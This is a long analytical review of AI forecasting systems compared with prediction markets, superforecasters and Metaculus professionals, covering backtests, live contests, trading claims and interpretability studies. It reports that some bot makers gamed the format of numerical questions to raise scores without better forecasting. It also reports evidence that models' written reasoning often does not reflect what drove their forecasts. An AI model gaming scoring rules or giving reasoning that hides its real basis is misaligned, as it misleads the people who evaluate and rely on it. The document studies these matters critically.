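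More accurate models did not contribute more. In the first round, the correlation between a model's Brier score and its contribution was 0.01. Across all rounds, the largest model contribution was 0.013 nats, from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. OpenAI's o3, one of the two most accurate models, contributed −0.001 nats. The measure is too noisy to rank individual models, but even the largest contribution is about a seventh of the superforecasters'.

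Most of these models had no access to news. Models can still know something about later events without it, as the closed-book test by Li, Li and Cong shows. They split the Brier score of a Claude Opus model into three parts on questions that resolved after mid-2025:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty = 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193.

Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, and resolution is the part of that variance the forecasts account for, about 16% in this study. The study has no market prices, so it can't show whether traders already had the information behind the forecasts. On resolved Polymarket questions, traders probably had most of it.

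Li, Li and Cong also found little benefit from newer models. On the same questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1, and the newer Claude Sonnet was no better than its predecessor. But a larger version of Qwen2.5, a much weaker model, scored 0.024 better than the smaller one.

### How much superforecasters added

The human result, from 23 superforecasters who each answered at least 20 of 56 market questions, shows that the measure can detect a contribution when there is one. The models' contribution on the same questions was −0.003 nats. The gap between the two groups was 0.087 nats, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.177, so the preprint's headline ratio of about 75 to 1 is very imprecise.

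The market price was also less accurate than usual on these questions, which left more room to improve on it. Its Brier score was 0.131, compared with 0.069 on all 256 market questions in the round.

The superforecasters may have beaten the market price partly because the price was old. It appears to be the freeze value, from ten days before the due date. The superforecasters' median scored 0.087 in the preprint, 0.044 better than that price. On almost the same questions, the price on the due date scored 0.100, according to Dominus, so about 0.031 of the superforecasters' advantage could reflect ten days of news. The superforecasters could also read the news and discuss the questions, while most of the models could do neither.

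### Research agents

Outside teams also enter systems with search and other tools. In the Vaticinus analysis, these did somewhat better than the other models, adding 0.0040 nats on average over 13 rounds. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the systems' contribution fell to about zero without the best round. Some of these systems search the live web, so they could have found newer prices.

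A newer price would have added much more than 0.0040 nats. For small adjustments to a probability p, the gain in nats is roughly the gain in Brier score divided by 2p(1 − p). On ForecastBench, the due-date price beats the freeze value by 0.0076 Brier points, and p(1 − p) averages about 0.08, so the gain is about 0.05 nats. The average outside system evidently captured little of the news that moved prices in the ten days between the freeze and the due date.

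The AIA Forecaster, the ten-agent system from Alur and colleagues, was less accurate than traders on a set of liquid markets, but averaging its forecasts with market prices improved on the prices alone. The test covered 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved between April 2 and May 23, 2025, each forecast at five dates, for a total of 1,610 questions. The market price scored 0.111 and the system scored 0.126, where lower is better. The best weighted average of the two scored 0.106 and gave the system a weight of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47.

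Copying can't explain this improvement, because averaging a price with a copy of itself changes nothing. But the two weights had to add up to 1, so some of the system's weight could come from softening overconfident prices. Leaked information could also have helped, since the test was a backtest with search, and Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. The five forecasts for each market share one outcome, so the 1,610 questions provide much less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would.

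On 76 ForecastBench questions, the same method gave the system a weight of 0.87 and the price a weight of 0.14. Despite the system's high weight, this is a weaker test of independence because the system had the price in its prompt. A forecaster that starts from the price and adjusts it sensibly has already used the information in the price, so adding the price again helps little. Here it made the forecast slightly worse, with a score of 0.079 compared with 0.075 for the system alone. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price gave no additional signal, which is true of the finished forecast but doesn't show that the system could have forecast as well without seeing the price.

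*LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports a less favourable comparison from Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that takes questions from prediction markets and controls which news the models see. The market price had a Brier score of 0.187, and the models scored between 0.18 and 0.22. All five models in the main comparison were better calibrated than the market, but better calibration doesn't require new information about individual events.

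The benchmark also calculates what a bettor would earn by following each model. Bets based on GPT-5, the best of them, returned less than a dollar for each dollar staked, and bets based on most models returned less than 90 cents. Betting on the market's probabilities returned about 90 cents. If GPT-5's forecasts contained information that traders lacked, it was not enough to make a profit. The comparison doesn't test whether averaging a model's forecast with the price would have improved on the price.

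### Mergers and earnings calls

When one company agrees to buy another, the target's share price shows how likely investors think the deal is to close. Suppose the offer is $50 a share and the shares would fall to $40 if the deal failed. A price of $48 then implies an 80% chance that the deal closes, since (48 − 40)/(50 − 40) = 0.8.

*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) compared such probabilities with AI forecasts for 404 large deals in 42 countries, announced between February and December 2025. Twelve research agents gathered evidence from merger agreements, shareholder records and expert commentary. They couldn't use the open web, which might have revealed outcomes. A version of GPT-4o then made the forecasts from their findings.

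Jajal and colleagues had trained this version on 1,244 earlier deals. For each deal, another model was given the outcome and wrote an example analysis. That model could cite only facts known on the forecast date, but it used the outcome to choose which ones to focus on.

About 84% of the deals closed as announced, so a forecaster could do well on an ordinary Brier score by always predicting success. The researchers instead used a class-balanced score, in which good and bad outcomes for shareholders each count for half. The table splits this score into two parts, and lower is better for both.

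| Forecast | Calibration error | Failure to separate good and bad outcomes | Class-balanced Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price, recalibrated | 0.016 | 0.183 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4o without special training | 0.089 | 0.111 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5.1 without special training | 0.110 | 0.103 | 0.214 |
| GPT-4o trained on past deals | 0.039 | 0.112 | 0.151 |

The models without special training resemble the analyst in the previous section. They separated risky deals from safe ones better than the price did, but their probabilities were so badly calibrated that they scored worse overall. Training improved the calibration and left the separation almost unchanged. The trained model's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.36 with the market's probabilities, so it was not repeating them.

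Jajal and colleagues compared the forecasts with the price but did not combine them. Any forecast that has a lower squared error than the price must get more than half the weight in the best weighted average of the two, so on these deals, combining the model's forecasts with the price would have been considerably more accurate than using the price alone.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the scores. Only about 58 deals ended badly for shareholders, and they account for half of the score. The tables don't include ordinary Brier scores, and the model's advantage might be smaller on those. The market's probability also depends on a guess about how far the shares would fall, so part of the model's advantage may come from errors in that guess rather than from predicting better than investors. A conventional statistical model that combined the market's probability with 26 facts about each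 deal also beat the recalibrated price, with a score of 0.186.

The AI system was also not fully independent of the market. Its sources could mention share prices, and the target probabilities in its training were partly market probabilities. When the researchers removed the market probabilities from the targets, the score worsened to 0.181.

The model's mistakes suggest that the price would have helped it too. Of its 100 worst forecasts, 60 were wrong mainly because the model lacked relevant facts or used outdated ones. It gave one deal a 75% chance, although the target's board had already publicly rejected it, which investors would have known.

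In *Forecasting Future Language*, the study of markets on which words executives will say, GPT-5.1 started from the market price and revised it. For each of 856 Kalshi contracts, the model received that price, the transcript of the company's previous call with investors and up to 100 news items, all from at least seven days before the next call.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with no evidence | 0.2635 |
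| With transcript and news | 0.1991 |
| With transcript, news and the price as one more fact | 0.1674 |
| With instructions to revise the price | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market price, 30% revised forecast | 0.1392 |

The model's revisions made the price less accurate on average, but mixing the revised forecasts with the original price improved the price's score by 0.0010. The score of a weighted average is a quadratic function of the weight, so the scores at three weights are enough to calculate the score at any other. The best weight on the model was about 27%, which would have given the same gain of 0.0010.

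The study reports no confidence interval for this gain, and one of its authors works at Kalshi. One passage lists the price's score as 0.1441, which would make the gain 0.005, but the tables consistently list 0.1402.

The model's apparent advantage when the market is unsure rests on only 38 cases, in which the price was between 50% and 70% and the model's revision fell below 50%. The model was closer to the outcome than the market in 22 of them, which could easily happen by chance.

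### Combining forecasters that make different mistakes

A forecast improves an average only if it differs from the other forecasts in it. For squared error, the relationship is exact:

error of the average = average error − spread of the forecasts around their average.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, another gives it 40%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. The average forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.16. This is lower by 0.04, which is the variance of the two forecasts. The same relationship holds when one of the forecasts is a market price.

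Researchers at Mantic, a London company that builds forecasting systems, looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions from spring 2025 (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*). They could use up to three forecasts from each of five models, which allowed 101 combinations. The best one used two forecasts from an open model that Mantic had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

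Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but removing it lowered the best combination's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination using the same questions on which they scored it, and they give no confidence intervals, so the exact gains are unreliable. They also made no comparison with market prices, and a model's forecasts can differ from those of other models without adding any information to prices.

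AI forecasts can help human forecasters only if the AI makes different mistakes. Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.963 between the errors of GPT-5 and human forecasters on 181 ForecastBench questions. The best cautious combination of the two forecasts had an error of 0.153, barely better than the 0.154 of a recalibrated human forecast.

The 0.963 correlation is hard to trust. Before recalibration, the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice what answering 50% every time would give. Telling GPT-5 to be contrarian cut its error from 0.451 to 0.216, which would also be strange if its original forecasts were sensible. The study may have matched some forecasts with the wrong outcomes. Even with correct data, subtracting the same outcomes from both sets of forecasts would raise the correlation.

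Byun and Wilder got a more plausible result when people and GPT-5-mini predicted the effects found in 43 social science experiments. The correlation was 0.216, and combining the forecasts reduced the error by about 3%. With a contrarian prompt, the correlation fell to −0.338 and the error reduction grew to about 6%, even though the model's own forecasts became less accurate. The experiments took place between 2016 and 2022, so some of the results may have been in the model's training data.

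### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies that combined AI forecasts with a price. The first figure is a rough conversion from nats.

| Forecaster | Price in the comparison | Improvement in Brier score over the price |
|---|---|---|
| General models, mostly without news (Vaticinus) | ForecastBench, apparently about ten days old | 0.0002 |
| Models without search, price hidden (Tiwari and colleagues) | Latest before the forecast | 0.0015 |
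| Models without search, price shown (Tiwari and colleagues) | Latest before the forecast | 0.0007 |
| GPT-5.1 with documents and the price (*Forecasting Future Language*) | Seven days before the call | 0.0010 |
| Ten research agents (Alur and colleagues) | Liquid markets at five dates | 0.005 |

Research is the most likely reason for the largest gain. In the merger study, replacing the agents' research with a basic summary of each deal worsened the score from 0.151 to 0.172. But web search also creates more opportunities for leaks, so some of the gain on liquid markets may not be foresight.

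The effect of showing models the market price is less clear. It halved the contribution of Tiwari and colleagues' models, but in the first ForecastBench round Vaticinus measured a contribution of 0.0008 nats without the price and 0.0028 with it. Both figures are too close to zero to show whether seeing the price made the models less independent.

An old price is easier to improve on than a current one, but only for a forecaster with newer information. Superforecasters and research agents on ForecastBench benefit from this. The bare models added little even to an outdated price because their knowledge ended months before the question opened.

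Thinly traded markets should also leave more for an AI to add. The results from Li, Li and Cong fit this idea, since the Claude models they tested did worse on heavily traded questions than on thinly traded ones after the models' training cutoffs. But the studies use "liquid" loosely. Vaticinus counts Metaculus as a liquid market, though nobody trades there. Alur and colleagues required only 5,000 contracts traded over a market's life, which would pay out at most $5,000 at a dollar a contract.

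The merger study doesn't fit this pattern. Professional investors trade the shares of large takeover targets heavily, yet the AI system beat the market's implied probability by a wide margin. Reading hundreds of pages of legal documents helps with this task, and a machine can do that for every deal. The share price is also a less direct forecast than a contract that pays a dollar if the deal closes, so traders may have known more than the probability calculated from it shows.

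## Live contests against human forecasters and traders

In a live contest, forecasters submit their probabilities before anyone knows the outcome, so neither training data nor search can reveal it. Backtests lack this safeguard. In one from 2024, a system by Phan and colleagues seemed to beat the Metaculus crowd on 177 resolved questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, points out that the system scored 0.0999 before Platt scaling, a correction not applied to the crowd's forecasts, and that its searches may have leaked outcomes. Halawi found that the result did not hold on a different set of questions.

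Bots in live contests can still copy the consensus, because a crowd forecast or market price for the same event may already be online when they forecast.

### What the bots could see

In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, a new question opened to the bots every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. The ten professional forecasters ("Pros") had three days for each of their questions, and the bots had the last 90 minutes of that period. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros could read one another's forecasts and comments, but the bots could not.

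Some of the tournament's questions appeared on the main Metaculus site too, so bots could also have copied the community forecast if it was already visible there. The site hides this forecast at first and reveals it later. In June 2026, for example, a new question on the home page was due to show its community forecast in four days, while older questions already showed theirs. Copying would have been a good strategy, since the community forecast has ranked in the top ten of the site's overall leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016.

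Bots could also look for market prices, since they search the web and Metaculus describes no block on prediction market sites like the one Alur and colleagues used. Some of the questions were the kind that traders also bet on, such as the April gasoline price or whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Copying market prices could have helped the bots catch up with the Pros, but it would not have put them ahead, because the Pros could look up the same prices.

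Tuning a bot to resemble the crowd did not work well. Metaculus adjusted a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to bring the model's forecasts closer to the crowd's on one set of questions. In the live tournament of autumn 2025, the adjusted bot averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the same model with the original prompt. One possible reason is that the crowd forecasts used for tuning were out of date, so the result is weak evidence of what a bot would gain by copying current ones.

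### Bots against professionals

Each season Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten leading bots into a team. It chooses them by their scores on questions that the Pros don't answer, so a bot can't earn its place through lucky answers on the questions that count. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score on a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

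where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the Pros gave the outcome 80% and the bots gave it 72%, the bots score −10.5. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | p-value (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
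| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 | 0.935 |

On average, the bots gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did in the second quarter of 2025 (93 questions) and about 1% lower in spring 2026 (99 questions). The spring p-value is double the one-sided 0.247 that Metaculus published, and the summer interval is a rough calculation from the p-value that Wilson reports.

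These results supersede Good Judgment's July 2026 remark that professionals lead by a large margin. That phrase came from Metaculus's May review, which covered only the first four seasons. Metaculus published the spring results in September and the summer results in December. The two sets of results don't prove that the teams are equal, since either team could be several points ahead and still produce scores like these by chance. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

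In the spring, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions. A split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if each question were a coin toss, so the Pros were probably more accurate on a typical question. The bots came close to a tie on average because many of their wins were by larger margins.

Those large wins are hard to explain if both teams were repeating the same price. They could reflect independent research or a difference in timing. The bots always forecast in the last 90 minutes, while a Pro who answered on the first day and didn't update the forecast would have missed two days of news.

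They may also come partly from the format of numerical questions, where forecasters spread their probability over a range of values. The bots were ahead by 3.47 points on these questions and behind by 2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions. Bots submit their ranges through software, while people have to draw them on a screen. Some bot makers used this to put all their probability on whole numbers when the answer couldn't be a fraction, which raised their scores without any better knowledge of the event. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it discovers the problem. It also warns that the samples for each question type are small.

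The bots and the Pros were also closer on individual questions in spring 2026 than in the second quarter of 2025. The 95% intervals imply that the bots' score on a single question typically varied around its average by about 18 points, down from about 42. The bots may have reasoned better, or both teams may have relied more on the same public prices. The spring questions may also have divided the teams less, since the summer interval is wider again.

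The best individual forecasters were still human. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Combining forecasts helps the bots only up to a point. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, worse than the team of ten bots, but in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Some of the bots' improvement seems to come from how they do research. Metaculus runs its own bots, which search for news once and then answer a standard prompt. At least one had reached the top ten in every earlier season, but in spring 2026 the best came 18th of 173. The leading outside systems do much more research before they answer. Nearly all of those whose makers replied to a survey also used a newer model than Metaculus's best bot, so it is hard to separate the effect of the research from that of the model.

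Metaculus notes that its Pro forecasters also use language models, so the contest is between automated systems and people who may have AI help.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest among people, with about fifty questions. Metaculus is offering $5,000 in prizes for the autumn 2026 contest. Bots can enter but cannot win prizes.

Copying is easier in the Cup than in the private contest with the Pros, because Cup entrants can read comments, look up market prices and see the community forecast once the site reveals it. They can gain by copying that forecast if their own forecasts keep earning points after the reveal, but not if Metaculus scores them at the moment of the reveal, as it often does on its main site.

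Specialised AI systems have finished near the top of the Cup. A system from Mantic came fourth in the one that ended in January 2026, according to *A Watershed Moment for Machine Prescience* (2026), a news report. In the spring Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third, Scott Alexander reported in July in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten). On August 20, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reported these interim standings and describes such contests as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

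With so few questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings. Laertes led the best human by 40 points, which is less than one point per question. In the spring bot tournament, the 95% interval for a leading bot's average score was about 8.5 points wide with 297 questions, and it would be more than twice as wide with fifty. The rankings also change quickly. When Alexander compared the spring results with the summer standings in July, only two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. Several companies enter bots, which makes it more likely that at least one will have a lucky season.

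The number of entrants can make a result look better than it is. A Metaculus bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the standard prompt came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But points add up over the season, so casual entrants fall behind by skipping questions. Among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot was also 33rd. The specialised systems near the top beat most of these committed forecasters too.

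### Trading profits

Live comparisons with traders are rarer and smaller. On the 64 markets that Alur and colleagues forecast in August 2025, their system had a slightly better Brier score than the market price, but they considered the sample too small to distinguish their accuracy. Trading profits are also evidence, because a trader has to do better than the price to earn them.

Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs g, the true probability of the event is p, and fees and other costs come to c. The expected profit from buying it is

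p − g − c.

If a trader's forecasts only repeat a price that is already right, the trader will, on average, lose the cost of trading. A lasting profit from betting on outcomes therefore requires an edge over the price that is larger than that cost.

Profit is also related to the logarithmic score. Suppose a trader with a forecast f spends a share f of their money on "yes" contracts at price g and the rest on "no" contracts at 1 − g. Their money is multiplied by f/g if the event happens and by (1 − f)/(1 − g) if it does not. The logarithm of that multiple is the trader's logarithmic score minus the market price's. Before costs, a trader who repeatedly bets this way makes money to the extent that their forecasts beat the market on this score.

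Astral Codex Ten reports that a founder of Preseen told Alexander an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, multiplying the money about 57,000 times. A thousand bets with average compound growth of about 1.1% per bet would be enough to do this, provided the trader could always find someone to take the other side of ever larger bets.

If every contract had been priced at its true probability, no betting strategy could have had more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. Luck would therefore be an unlikely explanation if this trader had been picked in advance, but the trader was not. People who lose their first $35 rarely go on to found a forecasting company or describe their results to a well-known blogger, so their results are seldom reported. If tens of thousands of people had made equally bold bets, one such success would not be surprising.

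Another founder, from FutureSearch, claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. Alexander believes both claims, though he allows that the second could be luck. The post includes no audited statements or lists of trades, so readers can't check whether the Kalshi trader added money along the way or lost money in other accounts.

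A program can also make real profits without forecasting. If a statistics agency publishes a figure that settles a question, and the winning contract still costs 60 cents for a few seconds, a program that reads the figure before other traders can buy the contract and collect a dollar. Or it can offer to buy a contract at 48 cents and sell it at 52, earning the difference from impatient traders without any view of the event.

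Thin markets offer another source of profit. Alexander points out that a person might spend hours finding and analysing a mispriced contract, but be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this on hundreds of markets a week. The AI then has information missing from the price, but perhaps only because nobody else thought the market was worth the effort. The founder who reported the Kalshi profits did not expect to repeat them, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits and similar systems were starting to compete for the rest.

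The month of Kalshi trading that Gu and colleagues studied is better documented. They describe individual trades and the model's reasons for them, so readers can see that the profit on the oil reserve contract came from noticing the timing of the official report. But a month is too short to show a lasting advantage. A convincing record would cover every account a company had opened, with deposits, fees and the time and price of each trade. Readers could then also tell whether the program bought seconds after the news or days before it.

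## Whether the written reasoning produces the forecast

A trading record can show that a system's forecasts beat the market, but not how the system arrived at them. The explanation a model writes before giving a probability seems to show this. Suppose a model reads that inflation fell in February, writes two paragraphs on what this means for the central bank, and gives a rate cut an 80% chance. A reader will naturally assume that the model based its explanation on the news and then used that explanation to reach its forecast.

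That assumption contains two claims. The first is that the forecast depends on the evidence, so the model would have given a different probability if inflation had risen. The second is that the model used the written reasoning to get from the evidence to the forecast, so it would not have reached 80% without that reasoning. If the model settled on 80% while reading the news and then wrote paragraphs to match, only the first claim is true. If it repeated last year's expectation of a cut, neither claim is true.

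A model's written reasoning could be equally persuasive whether or not it produced the forecast, because models learn to write plausible explanations for almost any conclusion. In the simulated-ignorance study, forecasts relied on hindsight even when their explanations showed no sign of it. To test whether the reasoning produced the forecast, researchers have to change the evidence or the reasoning and see whether the forecast changes.

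### Forecasts made before any reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) did both with two models that the company Eternis had trained for forecasting, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The questions, such as which court will hold a rapper's first hearing, call for short answers, and the prompt usually includes five news articles. The model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right.

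As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers while leaving the model itself unchanged. Sarfati and colleagues labelled thousands of the smaller model's answers as right or wrong and trained probes to estimate the chance that an answer was right:

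p = σ(w · φ(X) + b).

X is the table of activations, φ summarizes it (for instance, by averaging over the words), w and b are the fitted weights, and σ turns the result into a probability.

Given one right and one wrong answer, a probe applied only to the prompt scored the right one higher about 76% of the time. The main probe, which also covered the written reasoning, and the model's stated probability did about as well. The main probe therefore added little information about which answers were right. It was better calibrated than the stated probabilities, as answers the model put at 93% were right only 70% of the time, but a simple recalibration might have corrected much of the model's overconfidence.

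Other models' activations did contain information that their answers didn't reflect. For GLM-4.5-Air, a probe ranked answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's stated probability. *Reading Between the Tokens*, which tested seven models on six national elections, also found that probes sometimes predicted people's preferences better than the models' answers did. But a probe shows only that the activations contain information, which the model may not use in its forecast.

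Sarfati and colleagues tested the role of written reasoning more directly by making the larger model skip it. They added an empty reasoning section to the prompt, followed by the marker that opens the answer. On 67% of questions in the main test set, the immediate answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning. The figures were 64% and 56% in two sets based on Al Jazeera's reporting. The model's stated probabilities hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between those given with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points in the main set and by less in the others. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

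A model's reasoned answers also differ from one run to the next, so a match of 67% is higher than it may seem. When the smaller model answered each question ten times, between 30% and 66% of its answers matched its most common one, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed.

The model could still have used the evidence despite committing to an answer early, because the articles were already in the prompt. Even without written reasoning, a model processes every article before it produces the first word of its answer. The articles clearly mattered to the smaller model, which was right on 86% to 94% of questions when they contained the correct answer and on 26% to 33% when they didn't, although some of those articles may have leaked the outcome. The forced answers therefore count against the claim that the model needs written reasoning to base its forecast on evidence, at least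 for this model, but they don't show whether it used the evidence. If its answer stayed the same after researchers removed every article, that would be a better sign that it had absorbed the consensus or remembered the outcome.

For two-thirds of the questions, reasoning mainly made the model more committed to the answer it already favoured. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a similar habit in six older models, using this regression:

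change in probability = β₀ + β₁ × starting probability + error.

If forecasters can predict that further thought will raise their 80% forecast, they should already have given a higher number. So β₁, which measures how much the change in a forecast depends on its current value, should be zero. In step-by-step reasoning about forecasting questions, β₁ averaged 0.037 per step. At that rate, forecasts that start at 80% and 20% move about 2.2 percentage points further apart with each step.

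The combinations of model and prompt with more drift tended to have worse Brier scores, which suggests that the reasoning often made forecasts more confident but not more accurate. Such a drift could still be reasonable for a model that starts out too cautious.

### Removing and inventing evidence

Sarfati and colleagues tested which articles mattered by removing them one at a time from 354 questions and rerunning the smaller model, averaging its stated probability over three runs. Of 1,303 removals, 460 changed this average by more than five points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs on the same prompt, so a reader comparing the explanations would not have noticed that the missing article mattered.

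Some of these cases may be due to chance. If the stated probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 6 to 7 points, two averages of three runs will differ by more than five points about 35% of the time even when the prompts are identical, which is as often as they differed by that much when an article was removed. The measure of wording is also crude, because one new sentence can reverse an argument while most of the words stay the same.

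When the researchers altered the evidence, the probe's estimate and the model's stated probability moved in the same direction in 83.6% of 1,792 cases. They did so in 84 of the 107 cases (78.5%) in which the reasoning didn't change. The paper's abstract reports the overall result as probes predicting the direction of change in 84% of cases, which readers could mistake for success at predicting events.

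Chance would produce 50% agreement if rises and falls were equally common, but the paper doesn't report the accuracy of always guessing the more common direction. The probes were also trained on activations from the reasoning just before the stated probability, so they may detect a conclusion the model has already reached. If so, random differences between runs could move the probe's estimate and the stated probability together. The result suggests that the shifts in stated probability reflect something inside the model, but it is weaker evidence that the missing article caused them.

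The same study inserted a misleading article, written by another model, into the prompts for 489 questions. The forecaster accepted the article and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, mentioned it but resisted it on 14.7%, and accepted it without mentioning it on 2.5%.

Reversing or removing a key fact can show whether a model only repeats opinions from its training, because such a model's forecast will not change. The Eternis model's forecasts did change, but far too readily. A model that accepts almost any article will repeat whatever view dominates its search results, so the test can also reveal this second kind of repetition.

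Other models respond too little to news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) gave six small models real news about Metaculus questions and compared their revisions with the crowd's over the same period. The models matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) only 21% to 35% of the time. When asked only for the direction, the best model matched it 49% of the time.

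The scoring probably exaggerates the problem. In the main version, models chose from a ten-point scale, while the crowd could move by a fraction of a percentage point, and a model that kept its forecast unchanged counted as wrong if the crowd moved at all. The models, which had at most 8 billion parameters, apparently couldn't benefit even from copying the crowd, since adding its forecast to the prompt produced no measurable improvement.

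### Hiding names and suppressing hindsight

Researchers can check whether a model has memorized outcomes by replacing a company's name with a placeholder and removing the dates. If the model then becomes less accurate on past events, its memory may have been helping. But Gao and colleagues warn that masking leaves subtler cues in place. For example, a headline about a photography company getting a government loan to make drug ingredients would still point to Kodak.

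Masking can also remove information that a forecaster needs. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) gives the example of an announcement that signals deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but sensible cost control at a profitable technology company. The paper examines this with transcripts from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models can't remember what happened after these transcripts, so any accuracy lost to masking must come from the missing context. Only a larger loss on older events would suggest that memory had been helping.

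Another approach alters the model instead of the prompt. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of them active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. To change the model's behaviour, the researchers turned up one feature j by an amount α and fed the altered activations back into the model:

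new activations = W(z + αeⱼ) + b,

where z lists the strength of every feature, eⱼ selects feature j, and W and b convert the list back into activations.

They used old Kalshi questions to find candidate features. They counted an answer as reasoning from the period if the model chose the outcome that traders favoured at the time, and as hindsight if it chose an outcome that traders had not favoured but that did happen. They then looked for features that were more active in one group of answers than in the other.

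In Google's Gemma 3 model, only one of five candidates proved useful, a feature labeled "by and before". Turning up such features made models less likely to name a company's real takeover target when they were asked to forecast from about a year before the deal. In one example, a Qwen model had to name three companies that Microsoft might want to buy, as of January 1, 2021. It named Activision Blizzard, which Microsoft agreed to buy a year later, in seven of eight runs normally and in three of eight with such a feature turned up. Scores on general reasoning tests stayed broadly stable until the features were turned up too far.

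The experiments measured whether models named events from after the stated date. They did not test whether models forecast new events better, despite the phrase "improved generalization" in the paper's subtitle. Steering did not reliably change answers to the Kalshi questions, and adjusting the features linked to hindsight had no effect on any of the tasks.

In one steered run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the Activision deal had been announced in 2022 and so was "Not known in Jan 2021". Its final answer named Discord, Atlassian and Unity instead. This suggests that steering had not removed the model's memory of the deal. Leaving out a company because the deal really happened is also hindsight. A forecaster in 2021 might well have suggested Activision, since Microsoft had just agreed to buy another games publisher. Merchant and Levy assume that such deals are essentially unpredictable,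 so they count every correct name as leakage, even a sensible guess.

These results suggest that researchers can partly suppress the use of recalled outcomes without badly damaging general reasoning. They don't show that this makes the model a better forecaster, which would require the steered model to get better Brier scores than the ordinary one on events after its knowledge cutoff.

### Whether related forecasts fit together

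A model that bases its forecasts on a single view of the world should give consistent probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of an AI that puts both the Democrats and the Republicans at 60% to win the 2024 presidential election. Someone could sell it a one-dollar contract on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out no more than a dollar. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports substantial inconsistencies in such checks, even for models that reason at length.

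Coherence checks can expose a model that repeats the common view on each question separately, because those views may contradict each other, but not a forecaster who copies a well-run market, where traders remove most inconsistencies. The checks would catch a model that copied the Dallas rainfall contracts, which put a higher price on more than three inches of rain than on more than two, although any total above three inches is also above two.

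In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against each of 15 models. The models forecast the next day's return on a share, answering each question in a separate session. One model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 81.67% to the combined range. Buying a third of a contract on each of the two ranges and selling a third of a contract on the combined range would guarantee a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

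The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar against the most coherent model and 20 cents against the least. The models' accuracy differed far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models were usually more accurate, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster can be perfectly coherent while being certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%.

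Adding the company's name, a news headline, or instructions to follow a set forecasting procedure made the most coherent model's forecasts less coherent. Irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold. Such changes are hard to explain if each explanation describes a calculation from one stable set of beliefs.

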